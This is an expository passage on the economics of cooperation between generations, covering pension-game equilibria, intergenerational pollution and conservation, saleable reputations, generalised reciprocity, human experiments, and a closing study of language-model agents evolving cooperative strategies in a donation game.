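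A fixed gift worth 5 fails the test, since the first recipient gets 5 and a player who gives can't end with more than 3. Smaller opening gifts can pass it. Let a player who gives a fraction s of the full amount give up 2s, so that the recipient gains 5s. Player 1 receives the first gift, s₁, and ends with 5s₁. The player who makes gift number n later receives the next one, and ends with 5sₙ₊₁ − 2sₙ. Nobody gains by restarting if this is at least 5s₁, and when the two are equal,

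sₙ₊₁ = s₁ + 0.4sₙ.

These gifts grow towards s₁ / 0.6. No gift can exceed the full amount, so the first gift, s₁, can't be larger than 0.6. If it is 0.6, the gifts are 60%, 84%, 93.6% and about 97.4% of the full amount, and later ones keep approaching 100%. Player 1 gets 5 × 0.6 = 3. Player 2 gets 5 × 0.84 − 2 × 0.6 = 3, and every later player also gets 3.

If player 7 now refuses to give and starts afresh, player 8 will make only the opening gift of 60%. That is worth 3 to player 7, the same as player 7 would have received by carrying on.

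So a good deal of cooperation survives. Later players end with as much as they would have had if everyone had given in full from the beginning. The whole cost of starting gradually falls on player 1, who gets 3 instead of 5. When a successor arrives only with probability p, the same reasoning makes gift number n equal to

1 − (c / pb)ⁿ

of the full amount, provided that p × b is greater than c. At p = 0.5 the gifts begin at 20%, 36% and about 49%, so cooperation takes longer to build when the future is less certain.

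In Prescott and Ríos-Rull's example, people have 3 units of a good when young and 1 when old, and would most like to consume 2 in each period. If every young person gives 1 unit to an old person, everyone can do this except the first old person, who has already consumed 3 units when young and so is better off than the rest. To remove this advantage, the transfers must start at 1/3 and rise through 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3 towards 1. Every generation, including the first, is then as well off as if it had consumed 2 units in each period.

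Standard theory allows far more outcomes than this. It is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every young person to give 2 units. Each later generation is then no better off than with no transfers, while the first old person consumes 3 units in both periods. Prescott and Ríos-Rull consider such an outcome irrational because any later generation would rather be the first.

Money doesn't remove the temptation to start afresh. Prescott and Ríos-Rull imagine a young person who hears an old one explain the value of money and replies, "I might as well implement money myself and be the first old." In equilibria where money starts out less valuable, its value falls towards zero, so later generations would do better with a new currency. In their example, if the money first buys 0.9 units of the good, the next four generations can get only 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 units for it.

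Restarting loses its appeal if the old own something that the young can't reproduce, such as a fruit tree. Prescott and Ríos-Rull find that ordinary trade in such an asset meets their condition. This is true even if the tree bears no fruit, when it is simply a form of money that only the first generation could issue. But the owners can also exploit their position by not competing for buyers. With a tree that yields half a unit each period, the old then consume about 3.3 units, compared with about 2.7 if they compete.

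### Building cooperation slowly

In *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital* (2018), Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull developed the idea for governments and others who inherit wealth, debts or institutions from their predecessors. They keep the no-restarting condition and add a "no delay" condition, under which nobody gains by doing as they please now and leaving the next player to start the scheme. An organizational equilibrium is the best plan for its founder among those that meet both conditions.

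The second condition matters when the founder also has to contribute. Suppose the founder in the donation game has a predecessor to give to. If the plan called for full gifts from the start, everyone would end with 3, so nobody would prefer an earlier place in the line. But a founder who gave nothing and let the next player begin the plan would receive a full gift and end with 5. To prevent this, the opening gift must be worth no more than 3 to its recipient, which again limits it to 60% of a full gift. Bassetto and colleagues conclude that players must build goodwill gradually.

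The theory also applies to a single person who keeps putting off saving, whose present and future selves are like successive players. Suppose output is the square root of capital, and the person discounts each further period by 10% and also gives everything after the present half its normal weight. If each self responds only to the capital it inherits, the person saves about 29% of output. In the organizational equilibrium, saving gradually approaches about 43%, close to the 45% that the present self would impose on all later selves if it could.

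In *Institution Building without Commitment* (2024), Bassetto and colleagues use the theory to explain why climate policy has been slow to arrive and why tariffs have fallen gradually around the world. Both patterns fit the theory, but each could also have other causes, such as resistance from the industries that stood to lose.

The paper's online appendix connects restarting with memory through a game in which each player, once records are possible, can hide the record of the past, continue it, or start a new one. Players are willing to preserve the record only if nobody would gain by hiding it, acting as they please, and leaving the next player to begin again. A gradual plan can meet this condition, so the players keep the record.

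### Is restarting really possible?

The requirement rests on a doubtful assumption about what people will believe. If player 7 breaks one contract, player 8 may well suspect that player 9 will break the next. Player 7 then can't count on 3, let alone 5, and may prefer to honour the existing contract. In that case a scheme that began with full payments could last, although its founders did better than anyone since. Prescott and Ríos-Rull acknowledge that Hammond's game does not clearly define the option of moving to another island. A player who pays nothing might be founding a new scheme or simply keeping the money.

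Economists have also proposed less demanding requirements. Prescott and Ríos-Rull discuss one that Geir Asheim published in 1997, which permits many more outcomes, including full transfers from the start. They admit that their own gradual path is only one of many equilibria that meet Asheim's condition, and that the first old person would not choose it. Bassetto and colleagues note that a requirement can also be too strict, reporting that one attempt to extend a similar idea to players who inherit capital often left no equilibrium.

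Comparing generations is harder when their circumstances differ. Prescott and Ríos-Rull can adapt their condition to an economy that grows steadily, but they find it difficult to say in general what it means for one generation to do as well as another. For instance, if the first pensioners had supported their own parents without a public scheme, they did not get their pensions for nothing. A later generation that refused to pay would then not be in the same position as those first pensioners.

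The gradual plan leaves each player exactly indifferent between continuing and restarting, so anyone with a slight dislike of paying will restart. If later players can see only a limited stretch of the past, Bhaskar's argument applies again and the transfers disappear. Players who knew the whole past could prevent this by giving a little less to someone who restarts than the original founder received. But they would then be treating the new founder worse because of the past, which the no-restarting condition assumes people are free to ignore.

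## Giving to those who come later

In a pension scheme, the next player can reward a player who paid, but giving to later players has no such response built in. If player 6 has left before player 7 acts, nobody can reward player 6 for giving or punish player 6 for refusing.

### Generations that never meet

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the starkest form of this difficulty the "pure intergenerational problem". He set it out in 2003 and restated it in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), an essay on climate change. He imagines groups of people who live one after another without overlapping. Each generation decides whether to limit its pollution. Almost every generation would prefer that all of them limit pollution than that none do, but when its own turn comes, it prefers to pollute, whatever the others do.

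Suppose that limiting pollution leaves a generation 2 units worse off and saves the next one from a loss of 5. If every generation limits its pollution, each one after the first is 3 units better off than if none did. The first is 2 units worse off, because no earlier generation limited pollution for its benefit, so it has no reason to want the arrangement. If it pollutes, the second generation inherits no benefit and is in the same position as the first, and the same then happens to each later generation. Gardiner describes this as a domino effect. A pension scheme is much easier to start, because the first people to draw a pension gain 5 units without having paid in.

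Gardiner considers this problem worse than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because generations that never coexist can't agree on penalties or threaten to stop cooperating with each other. By contrast, countries that share a fishery can agree to fine any country that overfishes, or threaten to stop cooperating over trade.

The problem extends beyond pollution. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner distinguishes "front-loaded" goods, which benefit the people who produce them and leave the burdens to later people, from "back-loaded" goods, which do the reverse. Generations that care only about their own lifetimes will produce too many front-loaded goods and too few back-loaded ones. He calls this buck-passing, and thinks it can get worse with repetition. As the burdens build up, a generation in serious trouble may be justified in harming later people in self-defence,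 for instance by burning more fuel to survive a climate disaster that its ancestors caused. The delays can be very long, and Gardiner cites an estimate by David Archer that 17 to 33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years.

Gardiner doesn't think people are really this selfish. He suspects that many care about later generations, but that markets, and governments with elections every few years, give this concern little effect, so society behaves as if nobody cared. He also believes the basic problem remains when generations overlap, although overlap complicates it. Some economists have been more hopeful about overlap.

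### Making the pension depend on conservation

Rangel showed how a pension scheme can support giving forward even among selfish people. In his model, each player decides in middle age how much to give the old and how much to spend on something that only later people will enjoy, such as a forest. The next generation supports a player in old age only if that player did enough of both.

Suppose a player gives up 2 to support the old and 1 to preserve the forest, and a pension is worth 5. A player who does both ends with 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. A player who supports the old but cuts down the forest gets no pension and ends with −2. A player who does neither ends with 0. Doing both is best, although the player gets nothing from the forest. The pension scheme alone would give each player a net gain of 3, so players can give up as much as 3 to preserve the forest before they would rather do neither. If a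 successor arrives only with probability p, this limit is 5p − 2, which is 2.5 at p = 0.9 and 0.5 at p = 0.5.

The threat is credible because the player who carries it out gains from doing so, even without caring about the forest. Suppose player 6 cuts down the trees on part of the land. Under Rangel's version of the trigger strategy, player 7 refuses to support player 6 but still looks after the remaining forest, and player 8 then supports player 7 as usual. Player 7 ends with 5 − 1 = 4 instead of the usual 2, and cooperation resumes after one generation.

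This calculation doesn't include the forest's value to later people. Players could keep up a programme that costs 2 and is worth 3 to later people, but not one that costs 4 and is worth 400. The timing of the benefits doesn't matter either, so a chain of people who know only their neighbours in time could protect people born two centuries later. This partly answers Gardiner's doubt about overlap, but only for protection that costs no more than the pension scheme can support. The same threat could also make every generation spend 3 on a project worth 1 to later people, and Rangel shows that such overinvestment can be an equilibrium.

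Guaranteeing the pension weakens its link to conservation. Suppose the law requires everyone to pay half a pension, at a cost of 1, and guarantees everyone half a pension, worth 2.5. A player who does only what the law requires and neglects the forest now ends with 1.5 instead of 0. Players will therefore spend at most 1.5 on conservation, and nothing if the law guarantees the whole pension. Rangel argues that private retirement accounts have the same effect if their owners can draw on them regardless of what the next generation thinks of their conduct.

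A law that compels conservation has the opposite effect. If everyone must spend at least 1 on the forest, a player who does only that and pays no pension ends with −1. The threat of losing the pension can then make players spend up to 4 in total on the forest, because 5 − 2 − 4 is also −1. But Rangel notes that the living have an incentive to guarantee pensions and none to compel conservation.

Rangel also considers a version with voting, in which adults belong to seven age groups of equal size, one for each decade of life from the third to the ninth. Suppose the pension scheme is worth keeping only for people in their sixth decade or later. The oldest group will vote against conservation, because they would pay the tax but would not live long enough to lose another pension. Only three of the seven groups are then in favour, so conservation loses. If people in the four oldest groups become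 twice as likely to vote as younger people, the same three groups cast six of every eleven votes and conservation wins. An ageing electorate could therefore benefit later generations.

None of this happens unless voters connect spending on the elderly with spending on the future. Rangel saw little sign that they do, since public debate did not seem to link social security with the environment. He suggested that a constitution could make the link by requiring a minimum amount of spending on the future for every dollar spent on the elderly. He thought the link more likely within families, where parents understand that how they treat their children may affect how their children later treat them. Bhaskar's objection about limited memory also applies to the scheme.

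### Assets that the next generation will buy

People will also preserve something for later owners if they can sell it. Rangel gives the example of shareholders, who may gain from an investment that pays off long after they sell their shares, because it raises the price buyers will pay. This works because nobody can share in the profits without owning shares. Clean air is different, since people born later will breathe it whether or not they pay.

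*The Climate-Pension Deal* describes a series of payments for climate protection in which each young generation pays the old one. The net benefits arrive only after the first generation has died. In a simple case, the first generation spends 2 on protection that is worth 5 to the third. The second generation pays 2 to the first and later collects 2 from the third, which is left with a gain of 3. But the third generation will enjoy the safer climate even if it refuses to pay, so the payments need their own unspoken contract.

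A business's good name can be sold, because a newcomer can't use it without buying it. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, used this to explain how a firm can be trustworthy even though its owners change. In his model, a customer decides whether to trust a seller. If the customer doesn't, both get 0. If the customer does, the seller can honour the trust, in which case both get 1, or abuse it, in which case the seller gets 2 and the customer loses 1. A seller who trades once and retires would abuse the trust, so no customer would trust them.

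Now suppose each seller buys the firm's name from the previous owner, trades under it for one period, and sells it to the next. Customers trust the name only if no owner has ever abused it. If a trusted name always sells for v, an honest owner pays v, earns 1 and gets v back, ending with 1. A dishonest owner pays v and earns 2, but nobody will buy the ruined name, so they end with 2 − v. Honesty is therefore more profitable if v is greater than 1.

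The price must be higher if the owner may not find a buyer. If a buyer appears with probability p, an honest owner who bought the name at price v expects to earn 1 + pv − v, so honesty pays only if pv is greater than 1. But no one will buy the name if they expect to lose money on it, so v can't exceed 1 / (1 − p). At p = 0.8, any price between 1.25 and 5 satisfies both conditions. At p = 0.4, the price would have to be above 2.5, but nobody would pay more than about 1.67. A suitable price exists only if p is above one half, which is also the condition for a single seller who stays in business to remain honest.

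Buyers pay for the name only because they expect customers to trust it and someone else to buy it later. If customers trust nobody, names are worthless, and this is also an equilibrium. The arrangement also fails by backward induction if everyone knows who the last owner will be, since that owner can't resell the name.

It may also be hard to tell whether an owner has been honest. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that Kreps was concerned with events that the parties to a contract had not foreseen. If a firm cuts everyone's hours in a sudden slump, some employees may see this as fair and others as a breach of trust. In Kreps's account, corporate culture helps by giving people principles for judging such cases. Without an agreed standard, an owner might lose the value of the name after acting honestly, or keep it after cheating.

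*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* models a case in which clients can't see whether a firm's name has been sold or directly observe what kind of owner they are dealing with. Owners then buy and sell names in every equilibrium, even if the economy has a known end. A name can be valuable even to the last owner, who won't resell it, because a good record can attract clients. But those clients may be trusting someone who bought the record instead of earning it.

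Being able to sell a name can also do harm. In the model in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008), successful firms get the full value of their reputations when they sell, but earn a smaller premium for good performance while they are still trading. If people discount the future, everyone in the model is worse off than if names could not be sold.

*Social Contracts as Assets* (Kotlikoff, Persson and Svensson, 1988) extended the idea of a saleable asset to government policy. A government may want to promise low taxes on savings, so that people save, and then tax the savings heavily once they exist. People foresee this and save less. In the proposed solution, each old generation in effect sells a social contract to the young. As Rangel describes it, the young pay the old a large sum only if the old kept taxes on savings low when they were in charge. If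 a generation would gain 1 by breaking the contract but lose a payment worth 4, it has a good reason to keep it.

This contract protects each generation from its own temptation to overtax savings, whereas Rangel uses a similar payment to protect later generations. Both depend on the young being willing to pay, so both face Prescott and Ríos-Rull's objection that the young might prefer to start a new contract. If later generations would honour the new contract equally well, the old one is worth nothing and the young have no incentive to keep it.

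### Setting an example to one's children

Children may learn how to treat their parents by watching their parents look after the grandparents. Cox and Stark, in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Demonstration Effect*, suggest that this gives people who want support in old age a reason to help their own parents, especially when their children are there to see it.

Suppose that providing care lowers the giver's welfare by 2 units and raises the recipient's by 5. If a parent's example of providing care raises the chance that a child will care for the parent from 20% to 70%, the parent gains an average of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units, more than the 2 given up. If the chance would have been 40% without the example, the average gain is only 1.5 units, and the example isn't worth setting for this reason alone. The example must raise the chance by more than 40 percentage points for the average gain to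 exceed the loss.

The wish to set an example for one's children can explain giving to younger generations as well as to parents, Cox and Stark argue in *On The Demand For Grandchildren*. Adults with children have someone to set an example for, so they will treat their parents better. Older people therefore benefit from having grandchildren, which Cox and Stark argue is why some help their adult children with the down payment on a house. But there are simpler explanations. Parents may just enjoy having grandchildren, or give money when their children most need it.

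The demonstration effect has an advantage over a trigger strategy because it does not need the threat of punishment. According to Cox and Stark, a parent's good example makes the child want to care for elderly parents. Unlike the private feelings in Bhaskar's argument, this desire depends on how the parent behaved, so it helps to sustain the care.

The incentive disappears if people have no children, or if their children aren't there to see what they do. Children may also notice that their parents are kinder in front of an audience, and learn to be kind only when someone is watching. And the effect does little for distant generations. If a woman's son learns to care for her by watching her care for her own mother, she benefits. But if she plants an oak wood and he learns to plant one too, his trees benefit people who come after them both, so she has no selfish reason to set that example.

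### Kindness as a habit

People sometimes help a stranger because someone else has helped them. In generalised reciprocity, a person treats the next partner the way the last one treated them, passing on both help and refusals to help. A community might look after its forests this way, with each generation planting trees because it inherited some.

Pal and colleagues found that generalised reciprocity can sustain full cooperation in their population under the same condition as direct reciprocity, p > c / b, where p is the chance that a given pair will meet again. It works because someone who refuses to help may later be refused as a result. If Ann refuses to help Ben, Ben refuses Carl, and Carl may later meet Ann and refuse her. This can't happen in a line of players who each act once, so generalised reciprocity can sustain giving there only if people follow it out of habit or because they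 want to.

Even when people stay and meet again, the rule allows little forgiveness. With b = 5, c = 2 and p = 0.9, people using direct reciprocity can forgive up to about 56% of refusals before defecting becomes worthwhile, however large the population is. Pal and colleagues' formula for generalised reciprocity gives the same figure for a population of two, but less than 3% for a population of fifty. A refusal usually has to pass through many people before it reaches the one who started it, and anyone who forgives along the way can stop it.

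Forgiveness matters because people make mistakes. Suppose one player in a hundred forgets to give in a line of habitual givers. If nobody ever gives without having received, the first lapse ends the giving permanently. If 3% of those who receive nothing give anyway, giving eventually starts again after each lapse, and in the long run about three quarters of players give. More forgiveness would make giving more reliable, but in Pal and colleagues' population it would also make defecting profitable.

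People may not learn to use the rule even if it is an equilibrium. Pal and colleagues simulated populations of fifty in which people tended to copy those who were doing well and rarely tried something new. When everyone had to use generalised reciprocity, most people ended up defecting, even when b was five times as large as c and each pair met many times. Almost any new strategy could soon replace forgiving cooperators, while populations of defectors were stable. Earlier models gave similar results unless something else helped cooperation, such as a tendency for cooperators to meet one another.

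Generalised reciprocity, or passing kindness on, can even undermine more stable forms of cooperation. When people could choose between direct, indirect and generalised reciprocity, those who cooperated through direct reciprocity sometimes drifted into the generalised kind. While everybody helps everybody, the two rules lead to the same behaviour and payoffs, so nothing prevents the drift. But once most people had switched, defectors could spread, and cooperation rarely recovered. Direct reciprocity did better when people experimented more often. When about one in ten changes of strategy was random, most people cooperated through direct reciprocity, and generalised reciprocity did not take over.

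These simulations reward only material success, whereas experiments have found that real people do pass kindness on. Pal and colleagues suggest that the habit may have another origin and mention a neurological study linking it to empathy. If so, people might keep giving forward even when it doesn't benefit them materially, but the habit would still be at risk wherever those who take without giving do better and others copy them.

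## What people and language models do in these games

Economists test these theories by having people play the games for money. The players are usually strangers, and the experimenter decides what each of them can see and gain. In theory, players who can pay their predecessors may or may not cooperate, and selfish players will leave nothing for successors they never meet.

### Paying one's predecessor

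Offerman and colleagues ran Hammond's pension game with 77 students at Tilburg University. Each student had at most one turn, at a random place in a line, and saw every earlier choice before choosing. In the four lines that played without advice, players chose to pay only 5 out of 31 times (16%). Nobody paid any of those five players, so each ended with 15 guilders, the worst result in the game.

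The students had also written down beforehand what they would do at any place in the line and after any history. Of the 39 students who had no advice, 28 wrote that they would always withhold and 5 that they would always pay. Only two wrote anything like a trigger strategy. Most of these students don't seem to have thought of the cooperative equilibrium that Hammond expected players to settle on.

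The other 38 students read advice from an earlier participant, who recommended the simple trigger strategy and explained why following it would be in each player's interest if everybody did. Payments rose to 11 of 30 choices (37%). If the advice had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence that it helped is moderate.

The advice clearly changed how the students thought about the game. Twenty of the 38 now wrote a trigger strategy, and most of the twenty devised their own instead of copying the one they had read. The strategies they devised were usually more forgiving, but in most of them the player also withheld if they were second in line and had to make the first payment. Sixteen students still wrote that they would always withhold.

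Paying remained the worse choice on average. After the advice, successors paid 60% of the players who had paid and 29% of those who had withheld. Someone who paid could therefore expect 15 + 0.6 × 35 = 36 guilders, and someone who withheld could expect 30 + 0.29 × 40, or about 42. Successors did pay more often when a player had paid, as an unspoken contract requires, but the difference was too small to make paying worthwhile. With 29% of successors paying players who had withheld, more than 76% would have had to pay those who had paid.

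Offerman and colleagues then put the written strategies in random order a million times and computed the choices in each line. Without the advice, about 18% of the simulated choices were payments at every position in the line. With the advice, the share started at 37% but soon fell to 7%. The recommended strategy permanently stops paying after a single default, and 42% of the players always defaulted. The chance that three players in a row include none of these is about one in five, so an unbroken record of payment rarely lasts.

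A more forgiving recommendation would have helped a little. When Offerman and colleagues replaced the recommended strategy with tit-for-tat, payments still fell to 9%. With the defector-detector rule, which excuses players who punish a defector, payments averaged 23%. But a player who always withheld still earned about 36 guilders on average, while one who followed the rule earned about 34 and ran a greater risk of earning very little.

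The real students were less strict than their written strategies. Five who had chosen the recommended strategy later paid in the actual game when the strategy required them to withhold. They may have noticed how harsh the strategy was only when they had to apply it to somebody.

In a 1998 experiment by van der Heijden and others, cited by Offerman and colleagues, cooperation did not increase as people played an overlapping-generations game repeatedly. The game had a known end, so cooperation was not strictly an equilibrium. Practice would also be of little use outside the laboratory, because by the time people learn whether their children will support them, it is too late to treat their own parents differently.

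### Groups with a changing membership

Cremer's theory holds that an organisation can get more work from its members if they leave at different times. In *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, Xu and Potters (2018) tested this in two-member organisations, some of which replaced one member at a time while the rest replaced both at once. They found "at best weak support" for the theory. When members were replaced one at a time, newcomers took account of what had happened before they arrived, as the cooperative equilibrium requires, but this did not raise cooperation by much.

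Duffy and Lafky (2015), in *Birth, death and public good provision*, found a clearer effect in a different game. They put 152 students into groups of four and gave each student 100 tokens per period. Students earned 10 cents for each token they kept. Each token they gave to the group earned all four members 4 cents each, so giving a token cost the giver 6 cents and raised the group's total earnings by 6 cents. Each student would earn $16 per period if everyone gave everything, and $10 if everyone kept everything.

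Half the groups stayed together for 12 periods. The others lasted for 36 periods and replaced one member every three periods, so nobody played more than 12. Everyone knew how long they would play, and selfish players would give nothing in either kind of group.

Students in both kinds of group began by giving a little under half their tokens. In the fixed groups, giving fell to 5% in the twelfth and last period. In the changing groups, it was still 26% in the twelfth period and declined more slowly afterwards. Students who left a group that continued without them gave 16% of their tokens in their last period, compared with 5% for students whose whole group finished together.

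The theory treats these two situations alike, because nobody can repay a gift made in a player's last period. The difference in giving suggests that people give less at the end of an ordinary experiment partly because they expect everyone else to stop giving too. Over all periods, though, the changing groups gave 26% of their tokens and the fixed groups 23%, a difference that could easily be chance.

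Duffy and Lafky examined what sustained giving in the changing groups. Newcomers were equally generous whether they joined early or late, and all members tended to match what others had recently given. The steady arrival of generous newcomers therefore kept older members giving more than they otherwise would. The young gave more than the group average and those about to leave gave less, as in Cremer's organisations. However, newcomers knew nothing about the group's past when they first gave, so they can't have been following a custom they had seen older members enforce.

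Members also come and go in Japan's community unions, which people join as individuals, often because the union at their workplace won't help them. When a member has a dispute with an employer, other members turn up in support. *On the Mechanics of Human Cooperation* (Kandori and Obayashi, 2014) reports that one such union has resolved about 3,000 disputes and given rise to several new unions. This is surprising because turnover is high and members know very little about each other's past behavior, so a system based on reputation should work badly.

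Interviews with members suggested a simple explanation, which *An Alternative to Reputation Mechanism in Modern Society* (Obayashi and Kandori, 2016) turned into a model. Members help the people they have met while helping others. Suppose Aiko goes to support Ben in his dispute and meets Chie there. When Aiko has a dispute of her own, Chie will come. If Aiko had stayed at home, she would not have met anyone who would later help her. Members don't have to keep records or ask about a stranger's past, because they have seen each other help.

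In the model, this rule is an equilibrium, and following it is a member's best choice whatever they believe others have seen, so it is unusually robust to poor information. But a member who never expects to need the union again has no selfish reason to follow it. Kandori and Obayashi describe the rule only as a possible equilibrium. The case study shows that the union could work this way, but members may turn up because they sympathise with a colleague in trouble.

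### Leaving something for the next group

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) devised a game in *Cooperating with the future* that closely resembles Gardiner's problem of generations that never meet. Five people share a pool of 100 units. Each can take up to 20, and a selfish player would take all 20. If the group takes 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next five people. If it takes more, the pool is gone and all later groups get nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

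When each person decided individually, 68% took no more than 10 units, an equal share of what the pool could sustain. Even so, of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only 4 had a full pool to pass on. Two pools were still full for the third group and none for the fourth.

The arithmetic explains much of this. If 68% of people restrain themselves and all five members must do so, a group has a 0.68⁵, or about 15%, chance of succeeding. The actual rate of 4 in 18 was slightly higher, perhaps because someone who takes less than 10 can make up for someone who takes more. In most failed groups, only a minority took too much.

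Hauser and colleagues then let the groups vote. Each person named an amount, and all five received the median of the proposals. All 20 pools in this version survived until their games ended.

Under this rule, three restrained voters can overrule two greedy ones. If 68% of people had voted for restraint, a group of five would have had a restrained majority about 81% of the time. But voting also made people more restrained, and 88% now proposed 10 units or less, which raises that share to about 99%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rule itself, and the rest from its effect on behaviour. Hauser and colleagues suggest that many people will hold back if others do but dislike being taken advantage of. A binding vote removes this worry, because everyone receives the same amount.

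Voting still worked fairly well under worse conditions. A pool was about 5 percentage points less likely to survive when the chance of another group was 10 points lower, and about 15 points less likely when the amount a group could safely take was 10 units lower.

However, voting works only if it binds everyone. In another version, three members had to follow a vote among themselves, while the other two could take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the participants' decisions to simulate long games. Only 1.5% of pools survived fifteen groups under partial voting, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. They liken partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries.

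They also report that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones tend to have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, literacy, corruption and several other differences. This fits the experiment but is much weaker evidence, since democracies may differ from other countries in ways the comparison leaves out. The people who would inherit the pool had no vote in the experiment, just as future generations have none in real elections. The voting rule protected them only because most voters already wanted to, and a selfish majority would have used it to empty the pool.

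### One person alone and three together

If most people are willing to leave something for later generations, failures to do so may have more to do with the other people in their own generation than with the future. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) tested this at public science events in Montpellier. The pool held 60 units and refilled if a generation took no more than 30. In one version, one person decided for the whole generation and could take up to 60 units. In the other, three people could each take up to 20, without talking to one another.

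The payments were set so that, in both versions, the most a person could take was worth €9 and an equal share of the safe amount was worth €4.50. Restraint therefore cost a person the same €4.50 whether they decided alone or in a group of three. Each participant said what they would take in the first generation, a middle generation and the fifth and last, and the computer then drew which generation they were actually in.

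Of the 137 people who decided alone, 97.8% left enough for the pool to refill in the first generation. Of the 123 who decided in groups of three, 69.9% took no more than their share. Bayle and colleagues estimate from these rates that a pool would last 4.7 of the five generations with lone deciders and 1.7 with groups of three. The estimate somewhat overstates the difference, because some group members took much less than their share, which made up for others who took more.

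Being in a group of three made people less willing to hold back, and this explains more of the result than the difficulty of getting three people to restrain themselves instead of one. If group members had held back as often as the lone deciders (97.8%), about 94% of the groups (0.978³) would have preserved the pool in the first generation. At their actual rate of 69.9%, the figure is about 34%.

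Bayle and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person has to care about the future and also believe that the others will do their part. Let β be the weight a person gives to later generations and p their belief that the others will cooperate. A person who must take no more than z units for the pool to survive will do so if

β × p ≥ (20 − z) / (50 − z).

With an equal share of z = 10, the right-hand side is 0.25. Someone who is certain the others will hold back will do the same if β is at least 0.25, but someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance they will needs a β of at least 0.5. If the others are greedy and z falls to 5, the right-hand side rises to a third. When a person decides alone, p does not affect the choice.

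Another possible explanation is that some people want to take more and tell themselves that the others will save the pool anyway, an excuse that a lone decider doesn't have. Pessimists need reassurance that others will cooperate, but the same reassurance might lead people looking for an excuse to take more. Bayle and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected others to do, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

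The 97.8% figure probably overstates how carefully most people would behave. Visitors to a science festival probably care more about the environment than the average person, and €4.50 is not much to give up. These doubts matter less for the comparison between the two versions, because each visitor was assigned to one at random.

### Fines, self-interest and binding promises

Binding votes need somebody to enforce them. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) tested a remedy that needs no enforcer by letting group members fine one another. They ran 35 sessions with 420 students at two German universities, with four groups of three in each session. Each member of the first group received €10 and could contribute part of it to a common account. If the three contributed at least €15 in total, each member of the next group also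 received €10. If not, all later groups got nothing. Members of the fourth group made no decision and received €5 each if the third group had contributed enough.

In 18 of the sessions, members could see what the others in their group had contributed and could then pay €1 to take €3 from one of them. The number of sessions in which each group received its money was:

| | Sessions | Second group | Third group | Fourth group |
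|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without fines** | 17 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **With fines** | 18 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Without fines, 68% of students contributed at least €5, the same share that had restrained themselves in Hauser and colleagues' game. With fines, 79% did. Taken alone, that increase could be due to chance, but a small change in individual behaviour has a large effect when everyone's contribution is needed. If three people each contribute with a probability of 68%, all three will contribute 31% of the time. At 79%, all three will contribute 49% of the time.

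In the first groups that missed the target, 42% of members paid to fine someone, which selfish people would never do because they get nothing for it. They mostly fined people who had contributed less than the others. Over 90% of those who explained their fines mentioned fairness to the later groups, so people were willing to defend the interests of successors who could not defend their own. But the fines were expensive, and average earnings were not reliably higher with them than without them.

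In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) appealed to self-interest instead. They placed 430 students at the National University of Singapore in groups of five with a pool of 100 units. Taking more than 50 units shrank the pool to 70 for the next group. The researchers told half of the students that they had a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves.

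With this stake in the future, 46% of students took 10 units or less, compared with 36% without it. The stake was hardly large enough to make restraint profitable. A student who took 10 units instead of 20 gave up 10. Even if this saved the pool and kept the student's next share from falling from 20 units to 14, a 50% chance of those 6 extra units is worth only 3. The stake may have worked partly by making the future easier to imagine.

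The effect also depended on what the students could hear. Some played in silence, some to nature sounds and some to chatter from a busy cafeteria. With the chatter, students who had a stake in the future took more than those who had none. Chang and colleagues suggest that the chatter made people feel crowded and less confident that the pool would last. This explanation is a guess, and each combination of sound and stake was tested on only 14 or 15 groups.

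All but one of the 86 groups took too much, so neither a stake nor silence was enough to save the pools. Even fewer students showed restraint when they took their units over five rounds and could watch the group's total grow. Only about 8% took 10 or less. They always played this version second, so experience with the game may explain some of the drop. But a drop would also be expected if people stop holding back once they see that others aren't doing so.

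Another remedy is to have someone represent future generations. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) describes an experiment by Kamijo and others in which one member of each group of three spoke for future generations, and the groups then chose more sustainably. Halali and Perez (2025) instead let people bind later generations to continue cooperating, and many did even though it cost them something. This suggests that they cared about more than the next generation and did not trust it to be as careful as they had been. Outside a laboratory, a generation can pass a law or write a constitution, but its successors can usually change them.

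### Language models that inherit strategies

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve copies of the same large language model played a donation game with one another. In each round, a donor could give away any part of its resources, and the recipient got twice that amount. The donor could see how the recipient had recently behaved towards others. At the end of each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived into the next. Six new agents joined them and read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

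Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations and ended with much higher scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than groups of GPT-4o. When agents could also give up some of their own resources to punish others, Claude's scores rose further, but the other two models' scores did not. Even with the same model, some runs ended with much more cooperation than others, so the outcome depended a good deal on how the first generation happened to play.

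Copying the most successful agents can easily destroy cooperation, as it did in Pal and colleagues' simulations of generalised reciprocity. It didn't in the Claude groups, where donors could give less to agents with bad records. The Claude experiment shows that indirect reciprocity can survive, and even improve, when one generation of agents learns from another.

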